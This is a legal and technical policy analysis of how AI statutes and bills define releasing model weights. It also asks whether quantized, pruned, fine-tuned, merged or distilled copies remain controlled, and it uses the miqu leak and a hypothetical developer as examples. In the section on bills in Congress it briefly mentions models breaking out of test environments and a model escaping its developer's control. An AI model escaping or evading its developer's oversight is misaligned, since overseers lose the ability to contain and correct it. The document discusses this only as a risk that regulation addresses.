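Most AI laws use broader verbs instead of "release". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Any one of the four is enough, so the definition covers letting people use a model through an API, giving a hospital its own copy to use and modify, and publishing weights, which lets the public do all four. The law exempts making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it.

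This broad definition does little harm in California, where deployment mainly triggers paperwork. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A ban with the same definition would stop Larkfield from opening an API. The exemption would also make the ban too narrow. Meta shared LLaMA so that researchers could study it, and if that counts as evaluation, the transfers that led to the leak would not count as deployment.

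Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter well beyond the state. The FRONTIER Act repeats California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word, adding a reference to interstate and foreign commerce.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by counting the developer's own use of a model as deployment, along with making the model "foreseeably available" to third parties. The word "foreseeably" would cover a leak that the developer should have expected, as a negligence rule would. This version also forbade deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which came close to a conditional ban on release. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

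The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "making available on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles) lists libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The phrase therefore covers publication, transfer and access. The commercial condition is a weakness, since a university or a hobbyist could post dangerous weights without any commercial activity.

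The AI Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. A demanding definition is appropriate here because providers who meet it get an exemption in return. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

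The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is closer to a ban. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying advanced systems unless they comply with it. Deployment means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so this bill also covers all three acts. The programme would also prepare options for longer-term oversight, including, in the U.S. Senate text, "potential nationalization".

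The penalty in that bill is at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. A daily fine suits an API, because the developer can end the violation by switching the service off. It works badly for published weights. If the violation ends when Larkfield deletes its web page, one day of publication costs $1 million, a small sum for a company that trains such models, and the copies stay in circulation. If the violation lasts as long as copies exist, Larkfield can never end it. A mandate therefore needs to penalize the act of publication itself.

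| Text | Operative idea | Publication | Transfer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Make available to a third party | Yes | Yes, except for development or evaluation | Yes, with the same exception |
| New York RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | Use, or make "foreseeably available" | Yes | Yes, with similar exceptions | Yes, with similar exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Supply in a commercial activity | Yes, if commercial | Yes, if commercial | Yes, if commercial |
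| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release, sell or give access outside the developer's custody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these verbs would let a legislature forbid publishing weights without also restricting APIs. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball defines "distribution mode" and lists each kind separately: open-weights release, open-source release (which adds the code and training data), hosted inference through an API or user interface, and on-device distribution. A law with these terms could forbid open-weights release without restricting hosted inference.

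A ban that used Ball's definition of open-weights release, "making model parameters available for download", would need to add "to the public". Otherwise it would cover a private link for a single customer. The law would also need to say whether on-device distribution counts. If Larkfield sells a phone with the weights stored inside, every buyer has a copy, and a skilled buyer may be able to extract it. If the test is whether a stranger can get the weights, selling that phone in any shop comes very close to publishing them.

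The FRONTIER Act treats both an API launch and the publication of weights as deployment, but it lists "releasing a model weight of" a model as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that opened an API first and published the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would need a new assessment for the second step, even if the record from the first was reassuring. As with the diffusion rule's definition, "a model weight" could literally mean a single number. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial, and those criteria would probably provide a sensible reading.

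### The rule on files for printing guns

US export law already restricts posting certain files for making firearms on the internet. Under section 734.7(c) of the EAR, which dates from 2020, these files remain subject to export controls even after publication. The rule covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), when someone posts it online in an electronic format "such as AMF or G-code". The rule applies only if the file is also "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment.

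The test is whether a file is ready for a machine to use, because the machine replaces skill. A book of drawings can teach someone how a receiver fits together, but the reader still has to be a competent machinist to make one. Someone with a ready file needs little beyond the equipment and material. The rule therefore doesn't need to restrict books, drawings or discussion of gun design. The same reasoning supports banning the release of weights without restricting research papers, since a paper describes how a model works but the weights let someone skip the training.

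The word "ready" is inexact, because one of the rule's two example formats usually needs conversion before a printer can use it. G-code lists the movements a machine should make, while AMF describes an object's shape, which a program called a slicer usually has to cut into layers and turn into movements. The rule makes sense only if a file counts as "ready" when ordinary software can do the remaining work without much help from the user. Otherwise a person could avoid the rule by posting a shape file and leaving others to convert it.

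This difficulty is greater for weights, since no weight file runs by itself. If "ready" meant ready to run without other software, a ban would cover nothing. If it meant ready to load into popular software, a developer could avoid the ban by storing its weights in an unfamiliar layout, or by publishing a model with a new architecture before any public program supported it. The ban would then begin to cover the file once someone wrote a loader, even though the file itself hadn't changed. Gerganov took about a week to create a new format for the leaked LLaMA files and a program to run them.

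The ban should cover the weights in any format from which a competent programmer could recover them. That would have to include formats that no existing tool can convert, because the copies will still be around when somebody writes one.

The firearm rule has two further limits that a drafter should not copy. It applies to posting on the internet, so it does not clearly cover someone who hands out drives at a trade fair. It is also an export rule, so a site that admitted only US persons inside the country could offer the files without an export licence, whatever state law required. If a site offered model weights to every American, they would soon leak, as Meta's did when it limited access to approved researchers.

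### The argument over a ban in July 2026

Few large companies have defended a blanket ban on publishing weights. When the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing this. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) reports that most of the AI industry objected, arguing that holding back these models would do more damage to everyone who builds on them. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, while Anthropic did not sign.

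Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him as writing that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Amodei asked for export controls on powerful chips, measures against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

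Masnick was unconvinced, and complained that Anthropic would leave open-weight models legal while banning everything that makes them good. His suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic has published no weights and competes with free models. But Nvidia has an interest too, because people who run open-weight models need chips. The arguments are better judged on their merits, and the two companies' positions are close on a point that matters for drafting, since both wanted rules aimed at specific risks. Amodei's praise covers only models without dangerous capabilities, which leaves room to forbid publishing a model that fails its tests.

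A rule that required the same tests of all developers would still affect publishers more. A developer that offers its model through an API can pass a test by adding filters to the service, but one that plans to publish the weights has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so its tests have to measure what the model can do without them. The same model could reasonably pass the tests as a hosted service and fail them as a download, so the law would need to distinguish between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

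The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes almost the reverse of a ban. Leading laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, and in exchange would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This bargain also needs a definition of publication. A laboratory required to publish would want a gated download with a restrictive licence to count, which a laboratory under a ban would dispute.

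### The bills in Congress

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it within days. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the "release" of certain models judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so "release" had no public definition. If it means any launch, officials could keep a model off the market altogether, but if it means only publishing the weights, the company could go on selling access.

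Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

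The imminence requirement works much better for an API than for a download. If someone starts using a hosted model to help with an attack, officials can wait until the danger is close and then have the service shut down. With published weights, months may pass between the upload and the attack while someone removes the safeguards and makes preparations. The harm might therefore not be imminent while the government can still prevent publication.

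The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the current bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs argued that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy argued that developers should show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. The sponsors also describe the bill as a minimum standard that states may add to.

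*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill under which government evaluators inside the companies would test models before "internal or external deployment". Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Internal deployment means the developer's own use of the model. California's definition of "deploy" requires a third party, so it does not cover internal deployment, and a bill with this reach needs a wider term for the testing duty. A ban on releasing weights should not use that wider term, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers has not released the weights.

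Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (announced 3 December, via Targeted News Service) would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, whereas the SAFE draft would allow release unless the Secretary stepped in. This difference is mostly one of convenience for an API, which officials can order a developer to shut off at any time, but it can decide the outcome for weights. If Larkfield may publish unless someone objects, it can upload the files on a Friday evening, and an order on Monday morning will remove only the official copy. A mandate that relies on blocking orders therefore needs compulsory notice and a waiting period before publication. Requiring approval avoids that problem, but it gives officials more discretion and invites a constitutional challenge. Because of that challenge, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants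 speech protections built into any licensing of weights.

Hashim and colleagues point out that the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would set no binding federal safety standards. Another weakness of the July text was that it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the diffusion rule had, and let officials raise it but not lower it as algorithms improve.

Hashim and colleagues see timing as the main problem in the SAFE draft. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. During that time, a developer could prepare to publish a model without any duty to submit it for testing, and the Secretary could stop the publication only by finding out about it before the upload.

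## Is a quantized or pruned copy still the controlled model?

A rule based on whether a stranger can get a model's weights must specify which files contain them. Larkfield's request to post a 4-bit copy shows why this is difficult, because rounding changes almost every number in the files. Pruning can remove half the numbers and leave the rest unchanged.

### Rounding four weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a smaller set. If a model contains the weights 0.42, −1.37, 0.08 and 0.91, Larkfield might store each one in 4 bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is 1.37, so the program sets a scale of 1.37/7, or about 0.196. It divides each weight by the scale, which gives 2.15, −7, 0.41 and 4.65, and rounds the results to 2, −7, 0 and 5. The file stores those four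 integers and the scale. To run the model, the software multiplies each integer by the scale and gets 0.39, −1.37, 0 and 0.98.

The same procedure gives a closer match at 8 bits, where the integers run from −127 to 127, and a very rough one at 2 bits, where they run from −1 to 1.

| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.421 | 0.39 | 0 |
| −1.37 | −1.37 | −1.37 | −1.37 |
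| 0.08 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0.906 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Only −1.37 comes back exactly, because the program used it to set the scale. In a real model, the program works through the weights in blocks, each with its own scale. A block might contain 128 weights, very few of which stay the same. Smaller blocks fit the weights better but need more scales. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so its "4-bit" files use 4.5 bits per number. The program also rounds the scale, so even the largest weight in a block usually shifts a little.

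### How much capability survives

Quantizing a model to 8 bits reduces its performance negligibly, and quantizing it to 4 bits usually reduces it only slightly. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on mathematics, science and programming problems. Storing the weights and intermediate results at 8 bits had essentially no effect on scores. With only the weights stored at 4 bits, scores mostly fell by no more than about a point, although the smallest model's average dropped from 48.7 to 47.4. At 3 bits, the same model averaged 38.1 with the better of two methods. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on primary-school arithmetic.

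Newer results at 4 bits are similar for large models. In Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 4-bit version that the company published kept a median of 99.5% of the 16-bit accuracy across 35 benchmarks, after some extra training to make the rounded model imitate the original. A median can hide a bad result on one benchmark. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, mostly lost less than four points on reasoning tasks at 4 bits, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost more than four points on a hard mathematics contest. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely fell, so a regulator who relied on them would overestimate a compressed copy's reasoning ability.

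Below 4 bits, the method matters as much as the number of bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compressed Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The 16-bit model took up 96.8 gigabytes and scored 67.9%. At 3 bits it took up 19.3 gigabytes and scored 64.8%. At 2 bits it took up 13.1 gigabytes and scored 42.8%, but a method that gave more bits to the more sensitive parts of the model reached 50.3% at the same size.

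*GEMQ* (2026) also varied the bits from one part of the model to another, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score fell from 71.6 to 65.7 at 2.5 bits. It lost 15.7 points on a mathematics test but less than two on a test of everyday physical reasoning. *ProQuant* (2026) reduced most of the weights in such models to 1.5 bits per weight, and its method preserved performance much better than older methods, which lost heavily at that level.

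Training a model to tolerate the rounding makes the largest difference. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 4.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, after ordinary 2-bit rounding. With the extra training, a 2-bit version solved 78.3%.

Some developers now choose 2-bit weights for finished products. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model with 74 billion weights, most of them stored at about 2 bits each so that the model fits in 24 gigabytes. The report calls the compression "very aggressive and lossy by design". Nvidia reasons that a large model stored at low precision can outperform a smaller one stored at higher precision in the same space. A law that exempted copies below, say, 3 bits per weight would therefore exempt some very good models.

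### The miqu leak

A company has already lost control of an unpublished model because a quantized copy leaked. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The upload record, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists a 2-bit file of 25.5 gigabytes, a 4-bit file of 41.4 and a 5-bit file of 48.8, but no 16-bit version, which would have been nearly 140 gigabytes.

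Users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was the company's. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained the old model from Meta's Llama 2 so it could start working with a few selected customers. Mensch suggested an edit to the model's page, with the note "Might consider attribution", rather than demanding a takedown. The note is still in the upload record.

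The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early community tests, the copy equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest model Mistral had published.

Another user, 152334H, then converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits and a layout that common research software could load. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in rounding. In the four-weight example, it would write 0.39 into a 16-bit file where the original had 0.42. The converted model still scored 75.5% on MMLU. Given the same prompt, the 5-bit and 16-bit versions produced the same first 22 words and differed after that. 152334H described them as matching "roughly (but not entirely)".

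The new format made the model much easier to build on. 152334H's licence forbids merging the weights with those of other models, yet Hugging Face lists 50 merges made from the file, along with 25 fine-tuned versions and 14 new quantizations. As far as the record shows, none of the people who made these ever had Mistral's original weights. A law that covered "quantized copies" by name might also have missed the converted file, which was in an ordinary 16-bit format.

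### Cutting out weights and experts

Pruning can set individual weights to zero, remove whole layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model, delete experts. An expert is one of many parallel sub-networks in a layer, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The models in *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) have 128 or 256 experts per layer, and the router picks eight for each token.

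To choose which experts to delete, an engineer runs sample text through the model and scores each expert. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, REAP, that multiplies the weight the router gives an expert by the size of the expert's output, then averages the result over the tokens that the expert handled. Suppose one expert handles 10,000 tokens, with a router weight of 0.1 and outputs of size 2, and a second handles 50 tokens, with a router weight of 0.4 and outputs of size 3. The first scores 0.2 and the second scores 1.2. REAP would delete the first expert because it contributes little to each token it handles, whereas a method that counts use would delete the second.

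The choice decides whether the model still works. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, starting from a copy that was already at 4 bits. The result was roughly an eighth of the size of a 16-bit original. These are its scores in percent, where SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software bugs:

| Version of Kimi K2 | Short coding tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-turn tool use | Multiple choice |
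|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| Half removed by REAP | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |
| Half removed, least used first | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 43.9 |

Although both pruned copies have the same number of weights, one codes as well as the original and the other is useless for coding. The result also depends on the sample text. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text instead of code, some of the pruned models could no longer write coherent answers to programming problems.

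Jha tested how many experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could lose before it collapsed, keeping 75%, 50%, 37.5% and 25% of them. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, the full model and the half-sized one scored essentially the same, 89.0% and 89.6%. On a second programming test, the score dropped from 77.2% to 72.8%. HumanEval+ fell sharply, to 78.7%, when only a quarter of the experts remained. General ability declined much earlier. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than doubled on ordinary conversation once half the experts were gone. Choosing experts at random ruined both Qwen and a second model, Google's Gemma 4, and the best selection method for one worked poorly on the other.

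Jha presents this as a way to fit a coding assistant onto a machine ordinary developers own, and it is a good one. But an engineer who scores experts on text about one subject tends to preserve the model's skill in that subject and lose its other skills, which is awkward for a ban. Neither paper tested hazardous skills, but the procedure isn't specific to programming, and somebody could presumably use it to make a small model that is poor at conversation and still good at finding software vulnerabilities.

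### Four ways to word the rule

The narrowest wording covers a file only if it contains values identical to the controlled model's. It misses Larkfield's 4-bit copy, every file in the miqu leak and the 16-bit conversion. Whether it covers a pruned copy depends on how many values must match. If all of them must, the rule no longer covers the remaining weights once one expert is deleted, even though Jha's software checked that the surviving experts were identical byte for byte. If one match is enough, the rule covers nearly every model, because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values and two models with billions of weights are bound to share many of them. Requiring matches in the same position would remove these coincidences, but pruning moves the surviving weights to new positions.

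The diffusion rule's wording, "any value learned during training", clearly covers a pruned copy, because the weights that remain are still learned values. The copy also keeps the original's count of training operations, however small it becomes. The flaw in this wording is that it covers the ruined version of Kimi K2 as firmly as the working one.

Whether rounded copies are controlled is open to argument. Larkfield's lawyers could say that training produced 0.42, not 0.39. A regulator would answer that 0.39 is the learned value written less precisely, much as a person's height is the same in centimetres or in whole inches. The regulator's reading seems better, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of parameters does not mention rounding, so it does not require that reading. The lawyers' reading would also treat similar files differently. If the developer trained the model further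 to suit its 4-bit grid, as Nvidia did, then training did produce the rounded values and the argument for exemption mostly disappears.

A third possibility is to cover any copy produced by transforming the weights. This includes rounding, pruning and changes of format without listing them. It also includes the miqu conversion, if the law says a copy of a copy counts. Otherwise somebody could argue that 152334H transformed a leaked 5-bit file, not Mistral's weights.

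But transforming weights can also produce things that are not models, such as a digital fingerprint or a chart of how the values are distributed, which a researcher might want to print in a paper. The word "copy" probably excludes both, but a criminal law should not leave that in doubt. A safer definition would cover only numbers that can run as a model, if necessary after conversion. Fragments that cannot run alone would then need their own rule. Even with that limit, the wording would cover a model pruned until it can barely form a sentence.

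The last wording would cover only a copy that keeps a stated share of the original's capability, such as 90%. Capability is what the law is meant to control, and this wording would exempt the ruined Kimi K2. But the working half-sized Kimi K2 keeps 99% of the original's score on short coding tasks, 82% on multiple choice and 46% on multi-turn tool use, so whether a 90% threshold covers it depends on which test the law names.

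Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. The 2-bit Mixtral scores 42.8% on MMLU, which is 63% of the original's 67.9%. But each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores shows that the copy keeps only about 41% of the original's score above chance. Perplexity is an even worse legal test, since Jha found a pruned model that beat the original on perplexity but scored 58 points lower on programming.

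The law should compare a copy's capability with a fixed level, preferably the one that made the original a controlled model, rather than with the original's capability. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 50 on some test of cyberattack skill, and Larkfield's model scores 90. A copy that keeps 60% of that score gets 54, so it is still dangerous, but Larkfield could publish it because it falls short of the 90% line. If the original scored 51, a copy that kept 95% of that would score about 48 and be covered, although it is below the danger level.

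| Altered copy | Identical values | "Any value learned during training" | Any transformed copy | Keeps 90% of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | Free | Disputed | Covered | Usually covered |
| 5-bit leak converted to 16 bits | Free | Disputed | Covered | Probably covered |
| Half the experts removed, chosen well | Free if all values must match | Covered | Covered | Depends on the test |
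| Half the experts removed, chosen badly | Free if all values must match | Covered | Covered | Free |
| Fingerprint of the file | Free | Free | Arguably covered | Free |

A damaged copy may also do better in use than in a capability test. Most benchmarks allow one attempt. When Jha let models see the errors from their own code and try again, a single retry eliminated the 2-bit version's disadvantage. A short round of fine-tuning also recovered about half of the performance lost to heavy pruning. A developer that wanted to publish could easily, and perhaps honestly, submit a copy that scored below the threshold but performed better soon after people downloaded it.

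The law should probably cover every transformed copy that can run as a model, and grant exemptions based on capability. Before publishing, the developer would have to apply and show that the copy stays below the fixed level, even with retries allowed and after a serious attempt to restore its capability by further training. The developer, who has the original and wants to publish, would then be responsible for testing, and a poorly chosen benchmark would delay a harmless model instead of allowing the release of a dangerous one. This would burden people with good reasons to want small models, such as a clinic that needs one to run on its own computer, so the regulator would have to decide applications quickly.

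Larkfield could not post its 4-bit copy under this rule because, judging by the evidence, the copy would perform almost exactly like the original. Larkfield might get permission to post a heavily pruned translation model if testers tried and failed to recover the dangerous skills.

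## When does a fine-tuned, merged or distilled model stay covered?

Further training adds to a model, whereas rounding and pruning remove something from it. A mandate has to specify whether the further-trained model still counts as the controlled model. Larkfield's hospital wants a version trained on medical text. Almost every weight in that version differs from the original, but it can still do almost everything the original can.

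Several laws contain numerical tests for modified models, but their drafters wrote them for other purposes. If a ban on releasing weights borrowed one without checking whether meeting the test brings a model under the law or takes it out, the ban could exempt every derivative or almost none.

### Three ways to make a derivative

A fine-tuned model keeps the original's architecture and most of its skills. A little further training can also add a good deal to those skills, as it did with Mistral Large 4.

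Merging averages the weights of two or more models. If one model has the four weights from the rounding example, 0.42, −1.37, 0.08 and 0.91, and a second has 0.38, −1.31, 0.12 and 0.95 in the same positions, the merged model has 0.40, −1.34, 0.10 and 0.93. Merging needs no training data and very little computation, and the result often combines skills from the original models. It works only between models with the same architecture, and in practice mostly between models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Models trained separately tend to store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights ruins both copies.

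Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the original model, the teacher, without copying any weights. The student can have any size or architecture, and what it learns depends on what the engineer asked the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's answers about chemistry may learn very little about law.

A developer can also combine these methods. Nvidia made its 4-bit Nemotron by rounding the original model's weights and training the copy further to imitate the original, so the copy inherits both weights and behaviour.

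### What the existing tests decide

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on one billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced models, paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million. That implies a price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations, so the fine-tuning would cost about $420.

The diffusion rule allowed a large amount of further training on a published model before the new model came under control, which made sense because the original was already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, "whichever is higher". Somebody could repeat the $420 job almost 60,000 times before reaching 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

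In the rule's guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the 25 percent figure instead limits how much an operator may fine-tune a controlled model without permission. The fine-tuned model remains controlled.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The indicative test is whether the compute used for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^25. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Below the cutoff, the duties remain with the original provider.

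SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, also divided responsibility between the original developer and the modifier. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill covered models trained above its main thresholds and models "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A modified model below the fine-tuning threshold was meant to be a "covered model derivative". Above it, the modified model would have been a new covered model, and the modifier would have been its developer.

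A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature borrows the term, but one clause of its definition is faulty. The clause covers a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. At a million dollars per 10^24 operations, $10 million buys 10^25, so the clause read literally covers only jobs between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. The $420 job is too cheap to qualify, but it is still a derivative in Massachusetts because another clause covers "post-training modifications related to fine-tuning". SB 1047 had "unrelated" instead of "related", which is better for merged and quantized copies but leaves cheap fine-tuning dependent on the faulty clause. The drafters are unlikely to have meant to exclude the most common kind of derivative.

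The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 is the only one of these laws that mentions distillation. It treats a model as a frontier model if it was "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" and the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, the threshold counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies.

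| Test | Applies to | Effect of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091: 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, whichever is higher | Derivative of a published model | A free model becomes controlled |
| Data-centre guidelines: 25% | Fine-tuning of a controlled model | The work needs permission |
| EU guidelines: one third | Any modified general-purpose model | The modifier becomes responsible |
| SB 1047: 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Fine-tuned covered model | The modifier has a new covered model |
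| RAISE Act (June 2025): $5 million | Model distilled from a frontier model | The student is covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026): 10^26 in total | Any foundation model | The model is covered |

A non-release mandate needs to know when a derivative of a *controlled* model becomes free. None of these lines marks that point.

### Why a compute threshold makes a bad exit

If a drafter reversed the diffusion rule's allowance, so that a derivative of a controlled model was no longer covered once its further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations, hardly anyone who customizes a model would reach the threshold. A hospital with a 70-billion-weight model would have to train it on about 60 trillion more tokens, while Meta trained the whole of its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion.

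Larkfield could reach the threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, though. If each token passes through all of its flagship's trillion weights, that is about 4 trillion tokens of training, which would cost $25 million at SB 1047's implied price. Larkfield could keep training the flagship until the law no longer covered it, then publish a model that was probably more capable than the one it had been forbidden to publish. A threshold that ends coverage in this way exempts the derivatives that have had the most extra training.

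The opposite mistake is to treat any changed model as new and count only the operations used to make the change. The $420 job used about four millionths of 10^26 operations, so the resulting model would not be covered. Larkfield could fine-tune its model on any data for an afternoon and legally post the result.

A percentage between these extremes would not help much, because the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to how the model changed. A short training run can remove a model's safeguards and leave its knowledge intact, while a long one may only improve its Portuguese.

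The safer rule is that further training alone, however extensive, never ends a derivative's coverage. Two of the texts above already work this way. The FRONTIER Act uses a running total of operations, so a model that starts above 10^26 can never fall below it, at least if the count follows the model from one owner to the next. The diffusion rule's note on foreign-made weights keeps them covered after further training, with no limit on how much.

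A rule that covered every fine-tuned model permanently would be too harsh, since training can remove dangerous skills, as pruning can. The capability-based exemption proposed for compressed copies would also work for fine-tuned ones. The hospital's medical version would almost certainly not qualify, because training on medical text is unlikely to remove a model's ability to attack a computer network.

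### Averaging with another model

Merged models fit badly into definitions that depend on training. The diffusion rule covered "any value learned during training", but no training run produced the 0.40 in the example. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a model weight has the same problem because it requires a number "adjusted through training". SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing a model to more data, and merging uses no additional data. A court might well find that an average of learned values qualifies, but a drafter can avoid the argument by covering any weights computed from a controlled model's weights.

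Counting operations gives stranger results, because merging two uncontrolled models can produce a controlled one. Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same base model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and each uses another 8 × 10^24. Both models stand at 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold of 10^26. If somebody averages their weights, which takes a few minutes, the merged model's total includes the base run once and both fine-tuning runs, or 1.06 × 10^26. The merged model is over the threshold, although it may be no better than either parent. The diffusion rule seems to require this result, because it counts "all steps in the pre-training and subsequent training process", but it doesn't appear to have been written with merging in mind.

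A drafter might want to exempt a merged model when the controlled parent's share is small. The exemption would matter if the controlled model was itself trained from a published one. The leaked Mistral model, for example, was trained from Llama 2, whose weights thousands of people already had. For most closed-weight models the exemption would be pointless, because a model like Larkfield's merges well only with its own descendants, which are controlled too.

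If a controlled model is merged half-and-half with a published one, anyone can recover the controlled weights. If the published weight is 0.38 and the merged weight is 0.40, doubling the merged weight and subtracting the published one gives the controlled weight, 2 × 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.42. The same calculation works for every weight in the file, apart from small rounding errors. Larkfield could call its upload a new model, but any competent programmer could turn it back into the controlled one within an hour.

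Repeatedly averaging a controlled model with the published parent eventually removes the controlled part. After ten rounds, the controlled model contributes one part in 1,024, and rounding in a 16-bit file would destroy most of what was left. The result is practically the published model, so it would pass a capability test and no longer be covered. A merged model with any controlled parent should therefore stay covered until it passes that test.

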